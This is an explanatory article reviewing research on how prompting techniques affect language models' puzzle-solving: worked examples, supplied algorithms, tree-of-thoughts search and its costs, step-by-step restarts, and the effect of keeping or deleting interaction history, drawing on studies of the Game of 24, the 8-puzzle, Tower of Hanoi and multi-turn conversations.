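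Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to two kinds of error. Sometimes a model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies steps from it, and sometimes it fails to carry over a method that would have worked. Their example of copying is unconvincing because the step they criticize is correct. The problem asks for numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22, and the model concludes that the digits in the odd and even positions must each add up to 18. The two sums have to differ by a multiple of 11, and with these digits the only possible difference is zero.

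The second illustration is sounder. The problem forbids anyone from having a neighbour on both sides. The worked example, which was for a different puzzle, listed every forbidden pair, and the model should likewise have listed every forbidden group of three chairs. Instead it assumed that no two people could sit side by side, which is a stricter rule and gives the wrong count.

The same examples became useful when Wang and colleagues had a model compare the example problem with the new one, write down which ideas carry over, and then solve the new problem using only those notes, without the example. With this procedure, GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, scored 48% on AIME, up from 34% without examples. The procedure also gives the model extra steps to work on the problem, which may explain part of the gain.

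Adding examples can also lower accuracy on easier problems. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about worlds with altered rules, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly without examples and 88–98% of them with examples, depending on the rules. Among non-reasoning models, Gemma 2 27B fell to 7% with examples under one set of rules, while Qwen 2.5 72B stayed at 97% or above throughout. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested better examples, including solutions by DeepSeek-R1, with the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models. These examples generally beat the standard set of eight on maths problems but seldom beat a prompt with no examples.

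### When an example supplies what is missing

Examples clearly helped DeepSeek-R1 on one task, despite its developers' warning against them. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model had to infer from a product review's text which of five ratings it expressed. It was right 76.8% of the time without examples and 91.3% with 30. The line between a good review and a very good one is partly a convention, which the model can't work out by reasoning about a single review.

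The answer format is a convention too. Examples raised Gemma 4's score from 67.7% to 77.9% on the same competition problems where they lowered Ministral 3's. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma often didn't put its final answer in the box that the marking program checked. The three example solutions had the answer in the right place and probably corrected this, in which case the gain had little to do with mathematics. Something similar may have happened in Ovcharov's test, where Mistral 7B's score rose from 6.9% to 54.4%. Guessing among the seven categories would score about 14%, so the 6.9% suggests many answers were in a form the program didn't accept.

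In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) show how the same kind of example can help on one task and hurt on another. They tested GPT-5.2 on 60 science problems that each require a textbook formula. The examples were ten sets of measurements with the correct answers but no working.

Adding examples barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 73.2% to 71.8%, but it had large effects in both directions within individual subjects. In economics, GPT-5.2 fell from 88.3% to 72.7%, and a single example lowered it to 76.4%. Its written reasoning shows that it fell because the model sometimes estimated the answer from the nearest examples, whereas without examples it derived every answer from a formula. In geoscience, GPT-5.2 rose from 55.3% to 68.7%. On one problem about sediment settling through water, it had used the right law but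 subtracted a change in depth instead of adding it. The examples showed which direction was intended, and its score on that problem went from 26% to 100%. Three other models also lost accuracy in economics and gained it in geoscience.

Examples helped much more when Jang and colleagues replaced the scientific terms with invented ones. The mathematics stayed the same, but GPT-5.2 no longer identified which formula to use. It solved only 2.5–14% of the problems without examples, depending on the subject, and 22–40% with them. Invented puzzles may cause a similar difficulty, because a model can't retrieve a method by name.

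Jang and colleagues also tried examples with the full working. When these showed how to solve the task being tested, accuracy rose to about 99% in every subject. When they covered other tasks in the same subject, most of the benefit disappeared, and the economics score was 77.5%, still below the score without examples. This matters for puzzles in which one procedure solves every instance, such as the four-cube version of Tidy Tower. A detailed example could take a model from failing to nearly perfect, but the new score would no longer measure whether the model can find the procedure, only how reliably it follows one.

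Weaker models tend to gain more from worked examples. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on conclusions that normally hold but allow exceptions, such as the conclusion that a particular bird can fly. Examples raised Llama 2 7B's score by 29 points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 25, while most of the strongest models hardly changed. Examples can still help when a model uses reasoning. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), carefully selected examples improved Gemini 2.0's performance on unfamiliar algebra problems with and without its reasoning mode. The gains levelled off at around ten examples, and performance mostly declined beyond 50.

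### Putting the algorithm in the prompt

An evaluator can also give the model the general procedure instead of an example. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023.

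The reasoning models tested, all from early 2025, solved small stacks and failed completely on large ones. When Shojaee and colleagues added the solution algorithm to the prompt, the models failed at about the same number of disks as before. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble carrying out a sequence of logical steps, even when they didn't have to work out what the steps were.

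Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test results reflected a limit on output rather than on reasoning. The test required models to write out every move, and they sometimes stopped because the list was getting too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, the models wrote it correctly.

The reply is convincing for the largest stacks but less so for stacks of around ten disks, where the models were already failing. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, well within the 64,000 that the test allowed. Occasional mistakes are a more likely cause of those failures. One mistake fails the whole instance, and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of making all 1,023 correctly.

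Giving a model the algorithm would not remove a limit on its output or stop it from making occasional mistakes. The added text probably gave the models a method they already had, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the models in Lawsen's test could write the algorithm without help.

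## Prompting the model to search

In the Tower of Hanoi test, the prompt gave the model a procedure to carry out. An evaluator can instead have a program carry out the procedure and call the model only for small decisions. Tree of thoughts does this with a search through possible moves. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Tree of Thoughts* for problems where one bad early step can ruin the whole solution.

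### How tree of thoughts works

An ordinary chain of thought follows a single path from the puzzle to the answer, so a model that starts badly tends to build on its mistake. Tree of thoughts divides the solution into steps and has the model consider several options at each one. The designer chooses the size of a step, which could be one line of arithmetic, one word in a crossword or a whole plan for a piece of writing. A step has to be small enough for the model to suggest several different options, and large enough for it to judge whether each is likely to lead to a solution.

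The program then repeats a short cycle:

1. It sends the model a partial solution and asks for possible next steps.
2. It sends back each of the resulting partial solutions and asks how promising it looks.
3. It keeps the most promising ones and extends them in the same way, until they are complete.

The two main ways to organise the search are breadth-first and depth-first. In breadth-first search, the program advances a fixed number of partial solutions together and drops the rest for good. This number is the breadth of the search. In depth-first search, the program follows the most promising option until it reaches an answer or gets a rating below some threshold. It then backtracks, returning to the previous choice and trying the next option there. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for a number puzzle called the Game of 24 and depth-first search for small crosswords.

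### One puzzle and its model calls

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. Each step replaces two numbers with the result of one operation, so a solution takes three steps. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the player can start with any of six pairs. Each pair gives a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients, which makes 36 possible first steps.

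The program asks the model to propose some first steps for making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. The program then has the model rate each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to turn into 24. A quick trial shows that 4, 4 and 10 will work. No combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24, but the model may still rate that set "maybe". To reduce the effect of such mistakes, the program asks for three ratings of each candidate and keeps the best five. From 4, 4 and 10, the next step is 10 − 4 = 6, and the last is 4 × 6 = 24. The full solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

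The number of calls grows quickly. The following count assumes a breadth of five, a depth of three steps and eight proposals per request.

| Step | Calls for proposals | Candidates | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 11 | 88 | 264 |

One more call turns the best line into an expression, for a total of 276 calls, nearly all of them ratings. A breadth of one reduces the total to 76, but then a single bad rating can cause the search to discard the solution.

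Assuming eight proposals gives a total close to the real experiment's. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the program visited about 70 partial solutions per puzzle and made four calls for each, or about 280 in all. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) gives a much lower figure of 109.1 queries. The two papers probably counted differently, because one request can return all three ratings of a candidate. If those three ratings count as one request, the example above takes 100 requests.

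### The 2023 results

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that ranks puzzles by how long people take to solve them. The direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts each contained five worked examples.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens written per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% | | |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% | | |
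| Most common answer of 100 chains | 9.0% | | |
| Direct answer with up to ten rounds of correction | 27% | | |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree of thoughts, breadth one | 45% | | |
| Tree of thoughts, breadth five | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

The best-known comparison from this experiment, 4% with chain of thought against 74% with the tree, sets a single attempt against hundreds of calls. A fairer baseline is "best of 100", which counts a puzzle as solved if any of 100 attempts is right. Repeated attempts alone raised GPT-4's score from 4% to 49%, and the tree scored 25 percentage points higher while writing fewer tokens. The baseline even had an advantage, because it used the correct result to pick out the right attempt, while the tree relied on the model's own ratings.

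The tree cost over 50% more than the 100 chains because of the text the program sent, not the text the model wrote. Yao and colleagues list 1,400 prompt tokens per puzzle for the tree, but Sel and colleagues give 13,900. At OpenAI's prices at the time, $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand written ones, only the larger figure gives the tree's cost of about $0.74 per puzzle. More than half the money was therefore spent on resending instructions and examples with each call. The same money would have bought nearly 60 more chains per puzzle, but these would probably not have closed the 25-point gap, since GPT-4 had already failed each of the remaining puzzles 100 times.

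The score can vary between runs. The notes to the published code for *Tree of Thoughts* describe a later run that scored 69%, and attribute the five-point drop to randomness in GPT-4's output.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 100% success rate on 95 Game of 24 puzzles with a method that works on each puzzle both forwards and backwards. An earlier method that builds several trees reached 93.7%. With scores this high, the puzzle is no longer much use for comparing search methods.

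### What the model does and what the program does

In a tree search, a conventional program does a good deal of the work. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that models are poor at keeping track of a changing state, while a short program does it easily. The program therefore records which steps it has tried, which looked best and where to go next. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) divides the work in the same way. A search agent controls the search, and the model is a "stateless component" that supplies next steps and ratings.

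The program also starts each call with a fresh prompt. In the Game of 24, a request for next steps contains the remaining numbers but not the failed attempts on other branches. Using tree search is therefore close to deleting the interaction history.

Some programs also recognize when different orders of steps lead to the same position. For example, the steps 13 − 9 and 10 − 4 leave the numbers 4 and 6 whichever comes first. A program that compares the remaining numbers can treat the two orders as one position and skip the second set of ratings. A program can also discard illegal steps before requesting ratings. Sharon includes this kind of filter among the options for a tree search. Any gain from such a program would come from both searching and checking the rules.

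The model still matters a great deal. With the same kind of search, Yao and colleagues found that the weaker GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the puzzles. The success rate was 64% when GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, but 31% when the roles were reversed, so good proposals mattered more than good ratings in this puzzle. A tree-search score mainly measures how well the model suggests and judges single steps, and is little evidence of whether it could manage a long search alone.

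### Searching within one reply

A model can also write out an entire search in a single reply. Sel and colleagues gave GPT-4 five examples that included failed attempts as well as the solution. Each example showed a first operation, the steps that could follow, and a return to the start if none of them made 24. GPT-4 then did the same for new puzzles. Given 11, 10, 5 and 1, it began with 11 − 1, moved on when that failed, and found (11 + 1) × 10 ÷ 5 on the fifth first operation it tried. When given ordinary step-by-step examples instead, it answered ((11 − 10) × 1) × 5 − 1, which equals 4.

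This method, which they named Algorithm of Thoughts, solved 71% of the puzzles, compared with 69% for the tree. The difference of two points means little, since the tree's own score had varied by five between runs. The difference in cost is much clearer:

| Method | Queries | Prompt tokens | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts | 109.1 | 13,900 | 5,500 |
| Algorithm of Thoughts | 1 | 5,450 | 998 |

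At the 2023 prices, the single reply cost about $0.22 per puzzle, less than a third as much as the tree. The single reply's score could also have been higher. In 7% of the puzzles, GPT-4 found a solution but wrote it out wrongly or kept searching. Counting these as solved would raise the score to 78%. In another 9%, it reached its token limit before finding a solution.

The search examples came from the researchers' own attempts, so they contained human hunches about which steps to try first. These hunches mattered very little. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) replaced them with mostly random steps that ended in a correct solution, and the success rate was 70%. GPT-4 seems to have learned from the examples to try several options and backtrack. In the 2023 study, longer searches in the prompt also led to longer searches in the replies.

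A model that searches in one reply has to keep track of the state without a program's help. Sel, Jia and Jin found that in Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, GPT-4 often went back to an earlier arrangement and then made a move meant for a different one. They changed the examples in the prompt so that each step restated where all the blocks were and numbered that arrangement so the model could return to it. GPT-4's success rate was 35% with step-by-step examples, 45% with the original search examples and 82% with the new ones. The new examples also used random steps, but these had barely changed the scores on other tasks, so the restated arrangements are the likelier cause of the improvement.

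GPT-4 also scored 82% with LLM-Modulo, a method in which an external program checks each plan and returns the errors. Restating the arrangement used about a third as many tokens, 2,068 per puzzle instead of 6,453. Restating also beat the external checker by a wide margin on some other models, but I would treat those results with caution because Claude scored only 19% with the checker, compared with 43% in a single step-by-step attempt. A method that accepts a correct first plan should do at least about as well as one attempt, so the prompt or the answer format may have lowered the score with the checker.

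Search examples don't help every model. GPT-3.5 solved 3% of the Game of 24 puzzles with either step-by-step or search examples. After Sel and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 900 examples, it solved 12% with step-by-step examples and 63% with search examples. Fine-tuning changes the model, so this gain doesn't come only from drawing out abilities the model already had. But it suggests how a model could learn in training to search without a program or a special prompt, as reasoning models often do.

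### Search examples for reasoning models

Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested whether newer models still benefit from seeing a search. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, they used the 8-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a three-by-three grid. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the space. The goal is to put the tiles in order from 1 to 8, with the space in the bottom right corner. Every solvable board can be finished in 31 moves or fewer.

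The experiment tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on 50 randomly generated boards, ten at each of five difficulty levels. The models could not run code and had to reply with a complete list of moves, using at most 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes. An illegal move or a return to an earlier board position ended the attempt.

Each model received three prompts. One contained only the rules, the goal and the answer format. Another added three boards with step-by-step solutions. The last used the same boards but showed a search that compared the possible moves at each step by how far each would leave the tiles from their goal positions.

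Examples helped only GPT-5-Thinking, which solved 8% of the boards without them, 22% with step-by-step examples and 30% with search examples. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% without examples but did worse with either kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one board without examples and none with them, a difference too small to show that examples hurt. Llama solved none with or without examples.

GPT-5-Thinking solved four boards with the first prompt, 11 with the second and 15 with the third. The rise from four to 15 is unlikely to be luck, but the rise from 11 to 15 could easily be. The prompts differed in their instructions as well as their examples. The one without examples called for only the final list of moves and ruled out intermediate boards, while the other two included an instruction to think step by step. That instruction may have contributed to the gain, although GPT-5-Thinking reasons before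 it replies even without it.

The search examples were also too easy to teach much about searching. Their solutions took three, five and six moves, and every move brought a tile closer to its place. A player could solve all three boards by always choosing such a move, without going back. Harder boards often don't allow this. On one board that a model solved in the study, the tiles were 11 squares from their places in total, and the solution took 15 moves. Each move changes the total by one, so two of the 15 must have taken a tile further away. One printed example also wrongly lists tile 6 as a possible move, when the tile next to the space is 5.

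Examples changed how some models failed. GPT-5-mini became much more likely to ask for clarification or decline to give a solution. With the step-by-step examples, Llama often gave no list of moves that the program could read. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would miss these differences, and might conclude that GPT-5-mini had become worse at planning when some of its failures came from not attempting a solution.

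### Restarting from the last valid board

Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models up to three more attempts at each board they had failed. The program kept the moves made before the error and started the next attempt from the last valid board. In one condition it gave no feedback. In another it described the error, and in a third it also gave the length of the shortest solution from the current board.

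GPT-5-Thinking reached its best result, 68%, with the search examples and the most detailed feedback. When it had the step-by-step examples instead, its success rate fell as the feedback became more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both reached 18%, and could do so without feedback.

A restart can correct a model's mistaken record of the board. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro made several correct moves, and its next move was to slide the 6 down. It then wrote out a board on which the 2 had also moved down, a move it never listed. Its later moves were based on this wrong board, and the program soon rejected one. The restart gave Gemini the real board. On another puzzle, GPT-5-mini made 13 legal moves before its first error and six more before its second, then finished the puzzle in another seven. Together, these moves formed a valid solution, although none of the three replies would have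 solved the original board.

The restarts therefore do part of what a tree search does. The program stores the position and gives the model a fresh prompt, but it follows only one line of moves and never compares alternatives. It can also preserve a bad position, because the last valid board isn't necessarily closer to the goal than the first.

The improvement from 30% to 68% came at a considerable cost:

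| Model in its best condition | Boards solved | Tokens per solved board | Minutes per solved board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 34 | 75,284 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9 | 44,272 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 58,651 | 6.7 |

These averages leave out the boards that the models never solved, which took even longer. GPT-5-Thinking's solutions averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough.

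The study doesn't compare the restarts with the same number of new attempts from the original board, so it can't show how much the saved progress helped. Extra attempts alone could have produced a large gain. If each attempt had a 30% chance of solving any board, four independent attempts would solve about 76% of the boards. The real figure would be lower, because some boards are harder and a model may fail them every time, but repeated attempts could still reach 68% without saved boards or feedback.

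### Searching on a fixed budget

Most calls in a tree search are ratings, so a search can use fewer calls by doing without them. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) instead uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own words. The program treats a step as promising if the model was likely to write it.

Levin Tree Search gives each partial solution a score equal to its number of steps divided by the probability of the whole sequence, and always extends the one with the lowest score. Suppose a model gives one first step a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Their scores are 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, and 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, so the program extends the first. If that leads to two equally likely second steps, each sequence has a probability of 0.3 and a score of 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7. The program then extends the other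 first step, because its score is still 2.5. A depth-first search would have continued down the first branch and might have used the whole search budget there.

The formula also limits how long the search can take. If the tree contains a finished answer three steps deep with a probability of 0.1, the program will reach some finished answer after extending at most 3 ÷ 0.1, or 30, partial solutions. That answer may be wrong. If the model gives a wrong step a high probability, the search will move towards it, and there is no separate rating to correct the mistake.

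Levin Tree Search needs each step to be generated separately, because an option in a list depends on the options before it. In the Game of 24 example, generating the 88 candidates would take 88 calls instead of 11. The total would still be about a third of the original 276, because the search doesn't need the 264 ratings. The program also needs access to the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models don't always provide.

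Pendurkar and Sharon tested the method with four language models on Blocksworld, logic questions and sorting lists. With the same limit on queries, its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of the usual breadth-first and depth-first versions of tree of thoughts. This is good evidence that a program can use a small number of queries better by dropping the ratings, but weaker evidence for using a search program at all, because the competing methods were also tree searches.

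### Whether reasoning models still need a search program

A reasoning model can already try a solution path, check it and backtrack within its chain of thought. In the 8-puzzle study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this even in its visible replies. On its third attempt at one board, it dropped several sequences of moves, returned to earlier boards and identified one of its own moves as impossible. An external search would repeat some of this work and use many tokens. If each of the 276 calls in the Game of 24 example produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a single puzzle would take 276,000 tokens, more than three times what GPT-5-Thinking used for a solved 8-puzzle board, including restarts.

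There is little direct evidence on whether tree search helps reasoning models solve puzzles. In the *PUZZLEPLEX* experiment, o4-mini's gains with tree of thoughts may not have come from the search. The 8-puzzle study used reasoning models but no tree, and the best-of-100 comparison at similar cost used GPT-4 in 2023.

The errors in the 8-puzzle suggest that a program would help these models most by keeping the board correct, which doesn't require a tree. Measuring any benefit from the search itself would require comparing it with the same model reasoning alone, using the same number of tokens. That baseline is hard to beat because more reasoning can raise scores a great deal without any search program, as it did for GPT-5.2 on pencil puzzles.

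## Removing the interaction history

A program that keeps track of the correct board can also send the model the current board without the interaction history. This makes each prompt shorter and cheaper. Whether it also makes the model more accurate depends on whether the history contained clues needed for the next move, the model's own mistakes, or nothing useful.

### When the board is enough

A puzzle has the Markov property if its present state determines everything that matters for the next move. In Tidy Tower, for example, a player who sees the tower R R R G should turn cube 4 whether the tower started as R G G B or R R R B, so the history is redundant.

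Even in such a puzzle, a player's method may rely on the history. One well-known method for the Tower of Hanoi alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Someone who takes over a half-finished game can see every disk but not which one moved last. They could work this out from the position, because each position occurs only once in the shortest solution, but doing so takes some calculation. A harness can avoid this by sending the last move along with the board.

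In other puzzles, the history contains clues. A Mastermind player has to find a hidden row of colours. After each guess, the player learns how many colours are in the right place and how many are in the row but in the wrong place. Suppose the row has two positions, each red, yellow or blue. The player guesses R Y and learns that one colour is in the right place and the other is not in the row. That leaves R R, R B, Y Y and B Y. The player then guesses R B and gets the same answer, which on its own would allow R R, R Y, B B and Y B. Only R R fits both answers, but a model that receives only the latest guess and answer has to choose among four rows.

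The harness could delete the earlier turns without this loss if the state it printed showed every guess and answer, as the physical game board does.

In chess, the current position nearly always contains what a player needs to choose a good move, but it doesn't show how often it has occurred before, and the game is drawn once the same position has occurred five times. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had language models play more than 800 games and included the last ten moves in the prompt, partly because games without them had often ended in this kind of draw. A model that gets the same prompt again is likely to give the same reply, so two models can repeat a few moves until the game is over. A short list of moves is enough to reveal such a loop without including the models' old reasoning.

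*ChessArena* also has a "blindfold" mode, in which the model gets the moves as a long conversation and never sees the board. A few models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, still played competently. Removing the history in this mode would leave the model with no information about the position.

### How old turns could lower the score

The simplest proposed harm is length. A long prompt may distract a model from the part that matters, whatever the rest of it contains.

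A model may also repeat its own errors. Language models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

Finally, a model may stick to an outdated interpretation of the task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) gives a school maths problem in which a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model that is given the melting rate last may already have answered three hours. The right answer is five, because the boy gains only 12 snowballs an hour. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) points out that chat systems add a correction to the end of the transcript and leave the mistake above it, where it can still influence later replies.

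If the interaction history lowers a model's success because of its length, any shortening should help. If the errors in it are the cause, a history of correct moves may be harmless or even useful.

### Separating errors from length

Sinha and colleagues tested the first two explanations with a task that requires almost no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they answered without reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

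The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones to control how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that length does some harm. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong in a history of the same length. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost always right at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also did worse after one with errors.

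Qwen3 models with thinking mode on did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training with rewards for correct answers may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, and the prompt leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they handle each turn afresh. Their chains of thought didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

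Deleting old turns helped Gemma 3 12B, which answered without reasoning. The fewer recent turns its prompt included, the longer it kept the total right. The model's last reply had to stay because the current total appeared only there. Telling models to recheck their earlier total first was less effective. Gemma models improved in the early turns, but the extra text made them run out of space sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved.

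*TopoBench* reports a similar comparison in its injection experiment. Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 roughly the first 15% of a correct solution to a Bridges puzzle and asked it to finish. In other conditions, they lengthened this opening by repeating correct steps, added a move that broke a rule, or replaced the opening with one that went wrong at the first move but contained no obvious violation.

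| Opening in the prompt | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.7% | 82% | 32% | 66.2% |
| Correct, with repeated steps | 91.7% | 85% | 32% | 67.3% |
| Correct, plus one illegal move | 87.3% | 66% | 20% | 55.6% |
| Wrong from the first move | 93.9% | 43% | 8% | 45.4% |

The wrong opening lowered success by about 21 points overall and by 39 on medium puzzles. Correct text of the same length made no difference. On easy puzzles the model recovered fully from the wrong opening, presumably because it had less to undo.

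Each condition had 300 puzzles, but the overall rates match the rates by level only if some easy puzzles went unscored. This hardly affects the result, since the drop is still 20 points when the three levels have equal weight.

The researchers supplied the added text as a partial solution within a single prompt, not as a record of the model's own earlier turns. An instruction to continue a solution suggests that the solution is correct, and a model may abandon its own moves more or less readily than supplied ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong moves in the prompt hurt performance, but only indirect evidence about interaction history.

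Extra length did lower success in at least one condition. Maniparambil and colleagues repeated the experiment on Undead, a puzzle about placing monsters in a grid with mirrors. As before, repeating correct steps made no difference, but random control text of the same length lowered success from 44.7% to 35.7%. The content of the extra text seems to matter more than its length.

In another *TopoBench* experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 played hard Bridges puzzles through a program that applied its moves and drew the board on request. It solved 26% this way, compared with 40% when it answered in a single reply. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the growing transcript, which filled up with moves the model had made and then undone. The transcript's role is uncertain because the gap is seven puzzles out of 50 and they did not test the same program with the old turns deleted.

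### One call for every step

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) came closer to testing deletion itself. They used the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of *n* pieces face each other on a row of squares and have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. Solving Checkers Jumping takes (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 pieces on each side. They explained the best strategy in every prompt, so the models only had to carry it out.

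Pushkin and Abbé compared three ways of prompting a model to solve a puzzle. In the first, the model wrote the whole solution in one reply. In the second, it wrote as many steps as it could manage, and a program then started a fresh prompt from the position it had reached. In the third, the program made a separate call for each step, with only the rules, the strategy and the current position in the prompt.

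Separate calls generally worked best for the four models tested, which were o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and the thinking versions of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Besides removing the history, separate calls let the model reason at length about every step, which it could hardly do for 195 steps in one reply. Some of the advantage probably came from this extra reasoning.

GPT-5.2 was an exception, because it did better on the larger puzzles when it wrote several steps per reply. It could solve some hard steps in the middle of a reply that it got wrong when they came first, and once its first step was right, the following ones usually were too. Pushkin and Abbé conclude that correct earlier steps help the model with later ones. Selection may explain part of this pattern, because replies with a correct first step are more likely to have started from an easy position. Still, the result fits the *TopoBench*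 finding that correct text does no harm.

Separate calls have a serious drawback when a few steps are much harder than the rest. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more pieces on each side it got some steps wrong more than half the time. In this test the model also wrote out the new position, which became the starting point for the next call. If it misplaced a piece, the next prompt contained a wrong board and no earlier board to compare it with.

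Voting can't correct this kind of error. Suppose a program keeps requesting the same step until one answer leads every other by three votes, and the model makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, voting raises its accuracy to 99.9%, but if it is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 23%.

To solve this, Pushkin and Abbé restored some context. When repeated answers to a step disagreed, their program had the model write eight steps at a time, starting from the current position and from the previous one, and then took a vote among these longer replies. With this method, o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping with 13 pieces on each side in 76% of runs, whereas it failed beyond 11 when the steps were fully separate.

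A model can solve very long puzzles through separate calls when every step is easy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. According to Pushkin and Abbé, the system used nearly the same separate calls as their own test, but added voting and discarded suspicious replies. The voting was probably essential, because even an average of one error per million moves would ruin most attempts. The result therefore shows that a model can solve this puzzle with very little context, but not how much removing the history helped.

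### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In most puzzle tests, the first prompt contains all the rules. Laban and Hayashi studied conversations in which the user reveals the task gradually, so the model may answer before it has all the information it needs. They took 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school maths, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

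The 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received the original instruction at once. When all the pieces came together in one prompt, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the loss came almost entirely from the conversation, not the rewording. Scores in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

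The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were about a third longer on average, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model could later confuse with the user's requirements.

GPT-4o scored 59.1% when it received the pieces one at a time, 76.6% when the user ended that conversation by restating every piece, and 90.9% when it received the same pieces in a single prompt with no earlier conversation. The final message contained all the information in the last two cases, so the 14-point gap between them most likely comes from the earlier conversation. This comparison doesn't separate the harm done by the model's own replies from the effect of length.

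### Leaving out the model's replies

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, deleted parts of 350 real conversations between people and AI models, most of them five to ten rounds long. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open reasoning models then wrote new replies from the second round onwards. GPT-5 compared each reply with one that the same model had written with the full history.

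Replacing each earlier AI reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as or better than keeping the full text. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough too. When the researchers kept all the user's messages but replaced every AI reply with a placeholder, quality fell modestly. Deleting everything except the current message lowered quality considerably, even though 36.4% of the messages after the first could stand alone.

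Omitting the model's earlier replies hurts most when the user refers to something in them. In one chat, the user asked for citations and then wrote that the second one wasn't working. Without the citations, a model can't identify which one the user means. Follow-ups with concrete instructions are less of a problem, because the model can often start again from the user's messages.

In the main test, the earlier replies came from the original chats, so they weren't strictly the tested models' own words. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, two of the smaller models did better with the replies removed, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B did better with them kept. Whether a model benefits from seeing its earlier replies therefore depends on the model as well as the conversation.

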